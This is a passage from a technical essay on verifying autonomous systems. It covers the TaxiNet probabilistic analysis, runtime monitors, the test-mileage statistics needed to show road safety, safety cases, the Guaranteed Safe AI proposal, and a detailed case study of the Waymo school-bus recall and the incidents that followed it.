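Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for TaxiNet on a taxiway. The aircraft must never stray more than 8 metres from the centreline or turn more than 35 degrees away from it. Instead of analysing the camera and the network, the researchers replaced both with a table of how often the network is right. They sorted position into five categories and heading into three, and counted the network's answers on 11,108 images. When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the network reported:

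| Reported heading | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 67.5% |
| Turned left | 2,139 | 30.4% |
| Turned right | 148 | 2.1% |

They combined these shares with simple models of the controller and the aircraft to form a Markov chain, a model in which the current state determines the probability of each possible next state. The program PRISM then calculated the probability of reaching a forbidden state.

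The first two steps can be worked out by hand from the published tables. An aircraft on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, needs no correction, but its controller turns it right 26.6% of the time, mostly because the network wrongly classifies it as having turned left. This leaves the aircraft right of the line and pointing right. From there, the chance of another right turn, which in this coarse model takes it past 35 degrees, is 3.7%. The chance of passing 35 degrees this way within two steps is the product of the two, about 1%. Two left turns add almost nothing to that.

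A developer can learn from this which of the network's errors matter. The network often reports "left" when the aircraft is pointing straight ahead, and failures begin with that error. The absolute figure means less, because a single turn in the model moves the aircraft by a whole category. The model also draws errors independently at each step, while in practice a shadow that causes one error will probably cause another a moment later.

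The researchers also assume that the images in service come from the same distribution as the 11,108. For the same aircraft, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) instead uses no error rates and lets the network's estimates be arbitrarily wrong. This approach is safer but very pessimistic.

Peper and colleagues seek a middle way by replacing each probability with a range. The 67.5% in the table above would become roughly 66.4% to 68.6% at 95% confidence. A model checker finds the worst case within all the ranges, which gives a probability of at least 1 − β that the system is safe. The developer then collects data in the new environment and calculates the probability, 1 − γ, that the true values there fall within the ranges. If the network were right on only 550 of 1,000 images at another airport (an illustrative figure), 1 − γ would drop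 almost to zero, and the developer would know not to rely on the safety result there. Peper and colleagues have tested the method on a synthetic navigation task and a toy car that climbs a hill, both much simpler than driving on a city street.

### Monitors that run with the system

A runtime monitor checks whether the system is following a rule while it operates. It only needs to detect when a violation occurs or is approaching, so it doesn't have to predict every situation.

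Păsăreanu and colleagues added a monitor to TaxiNet that examines values inside the network. They had used a separate set of 5,554 images to find patterns in these values that always accompanied an error of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One such pattern appeared in 755 images. If the monitor detects any of these patterns, the system discards the image and takes another.

The monitor rejected 17.9% of the main set of images. This reduced the average error from 1.19 to 1.07 metres for position and from 7.9 to 6.4 degrees for heading. The monitor removes errors that matter, although the average improvement seems small for discarding more than a sixth of the images. Repeating the two-step calculation with the monitor's figures gives about 0.4% instead of 1%.

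The system gives up after ten rejections in a row. Rejections are not independent, because ten images taken in quick succession into a low sun are much alike. The system will therefore give up more often than the model predicts, which is about once in 30 million attempts if rejections are assumed to be independent, and it needs a safe way to stop when it does.

Monitors can also check the assumptions behind a proof. Seshia and colleagues suggest that designers find assumptions about the environment that are sufficient for Φ and that the car can check as it drives. Suppose a proof that the car can stop within 23 metres from 50 km/h assumes braking at 6 m/s². If the monitor detects a surface that allows braking at only 3 m/s², the proof no longer applies, and the car has to slow to 37 km/h to stop in the same distance.

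A monitor can only detect violations that show up in the information it receives. For example, a monitor that enforces a minimum distance from pedestrians, but gets their positions from the car's perception system, will report no violation when that system misses somebody. Leahy and colleagues point out that current methods also don't distinguish between a car that has left the conditions it was designed for and one whose model of those conditions was wrong from the start.

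### How far a fleet would have to drive

Road testing needs no model of the environment, because the cars drive in the real one. The difficulty is distance. If failures occur at random at a rate of λ per kilometre, the probability of none in n kilometres is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied this to road deaths in their 2016 report *Driving to Safety*. Americans were dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, so

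n = 3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

or about 443 million km. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph (40 km/h) would need about twelve and a half years. Injuries were roughly 70 times as common, so the same claim about injuries takes only 3.9 million miles (6.3 million km).

Those distances apply only if no one dies during the test. One death raises the requirement from 443 million km to about 700 million, and two raise it to 930 million. Many good fleets would have at least one death. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22% chance of covering 443 million km without one, and a fleet ten times as safe has a 74% chance.

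Showing that a system improves safety takes more driving on safer roads. Ghalan and colleagues cite a calculation for a motorway with one fatal accident every 662 million km, where showing an improvement would take about 6.6 billion km. The same statistics give roughly that distance if about five fatal accidents happen during the driving.

### What an update does to the evidence

The formula applies only if λ is constant, but a software update may change it. Suppose 3,000 cars each drive 300 km a day and the company updates them every six weeks. Each version covers about 38 million km. Even with no deaths, that distance supports a rate no better than one death every 12.6 million km, compared with one every 148 million km for human drivers at the RAND rate.

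Most updates change little, so it would be silly to discard all the earlier driving. A developer can replay recorded drives through the new software and find where its decisions differ:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + (rate of changed decisions × share of them that cause a failure)

Suppose the new version decides differently once every 10,000 km, and the developer can accept one additional failure per 100 million km. Then at most 1 in 10,000 changed decisions may cause a failure. By the 3/n rule, showing this requires 30,000 changed decisions, none of which causes a failure, and therefore 300 million km of replayed driving. A road test would need the same distance, but the developer may already have the recordings. As in NAVSIM, though, other road users in a recording don't react to the new decision.

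Changing a car's sensors makes verification harder. If a company moves its cameras or replaces a lidar, its old recordings no longer match what the new car would have recorded. Engineers can simulate the missing readings, but they then have to show that the simulation is accurate. Even an unchanged planner may behave differently, because the perception system makes different mistakes with the new sensors.

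A change in the environment can weaken the evidence from verification just as an update to the system can. Leahy and colleagues want an autonomous system to detect when changes have undermined its original verification and to warn its users that it has become less reliable.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case connects these methods by breaking a claim that nobody can test directly into smaller ones that people can. Suppose a developer claims that its cars will hit a pedestrian because of a missed detection at most once every 100 million km. Part of the argument might look like this, with illustrative figures:

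| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian conflict arises about once every 1,000 km | 3 million km of road driving | The fleet moves to a district with more schools |
| Perception reports the pedestrian too late in at most 1 conflict in 100,000 | 300,000 simulated conflicts without a miss, compared with track tests | Simulated images are easier than real ones |
| The car stops whenever the report arrives in time | A proof about the controller, and brake tests | Ice or worn brakes |
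| The car notices when it leaves its design conditions | Runtime monitors tested in fog and glare | The monitor relies on the camera that is failing |

Multiplying the first two rows gives one missed pedestrian per 100 million km. Supporting that figure by driving alone would take 300 million km. The developer needs only 3 million km here because the road driving only has to measure how often conflicts occur, and 3,000 conflicts are enough to estimate that to within about 4%. The developer uses simulation to estimate how often the system misses a pedestrian in a conflict, which is much rarer.

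The saving depends on the second row. If the system misses real pedestrians ten times as often as simulated ones, the true figure is one per 10 million km, and the other rows would not show the error. A reviewer should spend most of the time checking how well the simulation matches real streets.

Because each claim is separate, the developer can also see which ones an update affects. New brakes require rechecking the claim in the third row, and new cameras require rechecking those in the second and fourth. Leahy and colleagues point to "dynamic assurance cases" as a step towards keeping such an argument up to date. These cases link requirements to evidence that may change after deployment.

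### Passing every test of the wrong specification

TaxiNet's two requirements are to keep the aircraft within 8 metres of the centreline and within 35 degrees of its direction. An improved version that met both perfectly would still drive into a fuel truck parked on the centreline.

Every method above would have passed this system. A proof about the network would confirm that its position estimates are accurate. Closed-loop analysis would give a zero probability of leaving the taxiway. A simulation search could include the truck and still report no violation, and the monitor would raise no alarm, because the aircraft is exactly on the line when it hits the truck. A million kilometres of taxiing would also count as failure-free if "failure" meant breaking either requirement.

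TaxiNet only follows a line, and a real aircraft would need something else to watch for obstacles, so evidence of good line-following should not be treated as evidence of safe taxiing. With a truck, collisions in road testing would eventually expose a similar mistake, because people would notice them even if the specification didn't mention collisions. This is a good reason to keep some tests in which observers record anything that looks wrong, as well as violations of the written rules.

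### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Seshia and Stuart Russell, proposes extending the three-input framework to AI systems in general. A developer would supply a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The proof may set an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than rule harm out.

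A proof covers cases nobody tested, and checking a proof can be much easier than finding one. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write the proof and rely only on a small, simple checker.

Progress on verifiers gives the proposal some support. Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 competition, solved 3,108 problems with no recorded errors, and Ladner and colleagues report that its developers built it in two months using an AI coding assistant. Another entrant, an early prototype, gave 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, which shows why a tool's answers need to be checked. The organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof whenever a tool claims that a property holds.

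The main objection concerns the world model and the specification. In a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that our models of the physical world and measurements of its current state are not good enough to turn proofs into strong guarantees about what will happen. Writing the specification is no easier. "Cause no harm to people" would need a definition of harm that covers every way an AI could cause it.

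Defenders can reply that a model needn't be exact if it errs on the side of caution, and that a system can monitor its assumptions and stop when they fail. This works when the model is small and stopping is safe, as for a car that keeps its distance in a single lane. But when the model covers a whole street, erring on the side of caution tends to rule out driving at all.

The objection seems right about the near future. The analysis of TaxiNet assumes that future images will resemble 11,108 old ones, even though the system has only two simple requirements and a single line to follow. The proposal is more convincing for narrow parts of a system, such as a safety controller that takes over from a learned driver, where engineers can state the assumptions in a few lines and measure how often they fail.

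## Checking behaviour after release: the school-bus recall

In 2025 Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo found a cause, updated every car and filed a recall, but the incidents continued. US agencies have published enough of the record to show how one rule was defined, how the cars' perception and planning handled it, and how Waymo tried to fix a fleet already in service.

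All 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm (a sign that swings out from the side of the bus), according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The rule is strict partly because a bus hides children who cross in front of it.

An engineer still has to decide when the duty to stop begins, whether it applies to a car turning in from a side street, and what oncoming cars must do on a divided road, where state laws differ. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) defines the behaviour under investigation to include passing a bus that has only started to extend its arm. The agency also asked Waymo whether its cars treat school buses differently from place to place.

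### The first incidents and the recall

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car with no safety operator came out of a side street in Atlanta and approached the right-hand side of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm. Waymo's cars were covering about 3.2 million km a week, so the agency thought similar earlier incidents were very likely.

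Atlanta's schools had reported six cases since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The news from Atlanta prompted Austin's school district to check the video from its stop-arm cameras. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* explains that the district's bus drivers had not reported any Waymo cars, but the video showed 19 violations from 19 August, the first day of school, to 14 November, including one while a student was still in the road.

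NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The software has features that keep a car from blocking "priority vehicles", which include school buses. In a release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After the change, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could determine that the car was blocking the bus and drive the car on to clear the way.

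In a rulebook, two sensible rules would conflict here, one to stay stopped for a school bus and one not to block it. The software in effect ranked the second higher. According to Waymo, this caused no trouble until the new predictions began to trigger the second rule at bus stops. A developer who tested only whether the predictions had improved could easily have missed the change in behaviour.

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while analysing a rise in these events. Between 5 and 17 November they updated every car to prioritise staying stopped. Waymo filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. All of them had received the update more than three weeks earlier, so the filing did not change how they drove.

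### Incidents after the update

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin district told NHTSA that five incidents happened in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. These are weak evidence that the update failed, because they appear to be among the 19 incidents, the last of which was on 14 November, when some cars may still have had the old software. The district's 20th citation, reported on 1 December, is stronger evidence.

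In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two cars. The official who arranged the test told School Transportation News that "another two or three violations" followed (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). By late January, Austin had documented 23 incidents and Atlanta nine (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The NTSB later added a 25 March incident to its investigation (Talk1370, 2026, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*).

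On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the total is hidden and that opening a query is not a finding against Waymo.

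NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents came after the update shows that the update didn't end the problem, but not that it failed to help. If there were 20 incidents in the 10 school weeks before the update and 30 in the 30 school weeks after it (illustrative figures), 60% would have come after the update even though the weekly rate had halved. The fleet may also have grown, and districts were by then looking for violations, either of which could raise the count.

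### Which part of the system failed

| Possible cause | Evidence | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| The planner chose to move | Waymo's account of the priority-vehicle features | Strong for some incidents in autumn 2025 |
| A remote assistant gave a wrong answer | The NTSB's account of 12 January 2026 | Strong for that incident |
| Perception misread the lights or stop arm | A car asked whether a bus had active signals | Suggestive |
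| The written rule allowed some passing | NHTSA asked when Waymo's cars may pass a stopped bus | Not established |

The planner fault probably doesn't explain every incident, even among those before the update. Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the August release, but Atlanta's count starts in May. The recall report links only 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, while the two districts had counted 25 incidents by then. The mismatch in dates is stronger evidence than the gap in counts, because some incidents may never have led to a citation.

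Perception plausibly contributed, because flashing lights are hard to detect. Lidar can measure the shape of a stop arm, but a camera has to detect that a lamp is red and lit. If the lamp is dark for half of each cycle, a single image can't show whether it is flashing, so the software has to combine several images. Waymo told The Independent that it had worked with the Austin district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that its engineers were looking at detection, but not that they had found a fault there.

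A later recall also shows that one bad manoeuvre can have several causes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says Waymo's cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones because they wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. A better detector would fix only the failure to recognise the zone.

### The wrong answer on 12 January

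NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the clearest account of an incident after the update. At about 7:55 on a clear morning in Austin, a bus stopped to pick up students on an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

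Three vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, whose staff advise the car from elsewhere. A fourth vehicle passed. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. The vehicle behind followed, making six in all, and none of them crashed.

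The car's first decision was correct, and it committed the violation after the assistant answered its question wrongly. This incident doesn't look like the planner fault in the recall, in which a car moved to avoid blocking a priority vehicle. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its account doesn't include what the assistant could see or why the car needed to ask.

Developers should treat remote assistance as part of the system, with its own requirements for accuracy and delay. Suppose a car asks for help in 1 of every 20 encounters with a stopped bus, and assistants wrongly say "No" in 1 of every 200 answers. If the car always obeys, the resulting violation rate is

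1/20 × 1/200 = 1/4,000

At 4,000 encounters a week, that is one violation a week, even if the planner never makes a mistake. (These figures are illustrative.)

Asking a second assistant would reduce the errors, but both might misread the same unclear video. The car could also stay stopped while its own cameras detect an extended arm, whatever the assistant says. That would sometimes leave it waiting behind a bus with a broken arm, but a delay of usually a few minutes is better than the risk of killing a child.

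Delay matters too. Waymo told California's regulator that during the San Francisco power failure, its cars waited for answers that came too slowly. In its December letter, NHTSA asked when the car requested help and asked for any video of the assistance. In a later investigation of Waymo, NHTSA also asked where the assistance was located and how much delay it involved.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

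Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the November update had improved performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers" (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). This could be true, since people often pass stopped buses. Five other vehicles did so on 12 January, and School Bus Fleet cites a 2025 survey that put violations at about 39.3 million.

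To test the claim, we would need to compare violation rates rather than counts. That requires knowing how often each group met a stopped bus and how often it passed illegally, on the same roads and at the same hours. We should also include only vehicles with a clear way past, because a driver stuck behind another stopped car can't break the rule. Stop-arm video could show many of the violations for both groups, but someone would also have to count the vehicles that stopped. Waymo's Safety Board looked at human violation rates before it decided on the recall, but the recall report doesn't give the figures.

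Waymo also cites its crash record. It claims 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with pedestrian injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that two independent analyses support the view that its cars are safer. This is good evidence of overall safety but little evidence of how the cars behave around school buses. Waymo reported no collisions from the recalled behaviour, so its crash statistics don't include those violations.

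The recall report adds that the cars' pedestrian sensors stayed fully functional while the cars passed the buses. This lowers the risk to children in plain view, but no sensor on the car can detect a child behind the bus.

Even proof that the cars do better on average wouldn't excuse one for passing a stopped school bus, for the same reason Koopman and Widen give about running red lights. A fault in shared software can also recur wherever the same conditions arise. Digital Trends' *Waymo’s driverless cars keep getting parking tickets in Austin* illustrates this with a less dangerous rule, since 64 of the cars' 83 parking citations in the city involved tow-away zones. Where the law accepts occasional violations, as Britain's Act does, the regulator still has to set a tolerable rate.

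### How to test a fix

A sensible first test is to replay the recorded violations through the old and new software, where the old version should drive on and the new one should stay stopped. Replay suits this case better than most because the bus is stationary and the correct response is to wait, but it checks only the scenes that engineers already have.

They should then vary those scenes in simulation and on a track, with different buses, light patterns, lanes and directions of approach. Some tests should include an ambulance behind the car, because the update changed what happens when staying stopped blocks another vehicle. Others should include the remote assistants, who could answer staged questions mixed with real ones so the company can measure their error rate.

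The four-hour test in Austin was too short to establish a low violation rate. If each of the two cars met a bus every two minutes (an illustrative pace), they had 240 encounters in total. By the 3/n rule, even no violations would show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below one in 80 encounters. The test could still have been useful for collecting images of different lights.

Service on the road provides many more encounters. Peña said in January 2026 that Waymo's cars safely handle thousands a week across the country. The last column assumes 3,000:

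| Claimed violation rate | Encounters needed with no violation | Encounters needed with one violation | Time needed with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 1 week |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 10 weeks |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 | 100 weeks |

A hundred school weeks is nearly three school years, and each software update in that time would weaken the evidence from earlier encounters.

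The same calculation helps interpret Waymo's statement that it has received no citations since March 2026. Suppose there were 20 school weeks between March and November. At 3,000 encounters a week, the cars met 60,000 stopped buses, and if they passed none illegally, the violation rate is probably below 1 in 20,000. But a missing citation doesn't prove that the car stopped. Waymo says that the first known case of the recalled fault led to no citation. If only a tenth of the encounters involved buses whose cameras would reliably have produced a ticket, we can conclude only that the rate is probably below 1 in 2,000. Waymo could estimate the rate much better from its own logs.

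### What to log and when to act

NHTSA's information request is a useful model for those logs. For each car, it asks how many times the car has met a stopped school bus, which is the denominator for any violation rate. For each incident, it asks for:

- the exact software version, which shows whether the car had the update
- video from at least 30 seconds before the violation until at least 30 seconds after it
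- the car's planned path and the paths it predicted for other road users, which help to separate a planning fault from a prediction fault
- any request for remote assistance and video of the assistance given
- whether the car was within its operational design domain and whether any part was working in a degraded state

A developer would also need to record the perception system's output for the lights and the stop arm. The log of encounters must include those without a violation, and the developer shouldn't rely only on the car's own detector to find buses, because a bus that the car failed to recognise would then be missing from both the violations and the total. School districts' video offers an independent check, as it did in Austin.

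UN Regulation No. 185 requires manufacturers to monitor automated cars in service and fit them with data recorders, though it won't apply to Waymo's American fleet. The school-bus incidents give manufacturers that have to comply a reason to monitor illegal manoeuvres as well as collisions, and to keep monitoring after a repair.

Someone also has to decide what the cars may do while the cause is still uncertain. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3:00 to 7:00 in the afternoon until it could guarantee compliance, and Waymo refused. Guaranteed compliance is unattainable, and if Waymo's crash figures are right, sending its passengers to human drivers could cause some injuries. But Waymo could have restricted its service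 by keeping cars away from scheduled bus stops at those hours, or by requiring a second assistant to confirm before any car passed a stopped bus. Before release, a company can set the violation rate that triggers such limits and the number of encounters without a violation needed to lift them.
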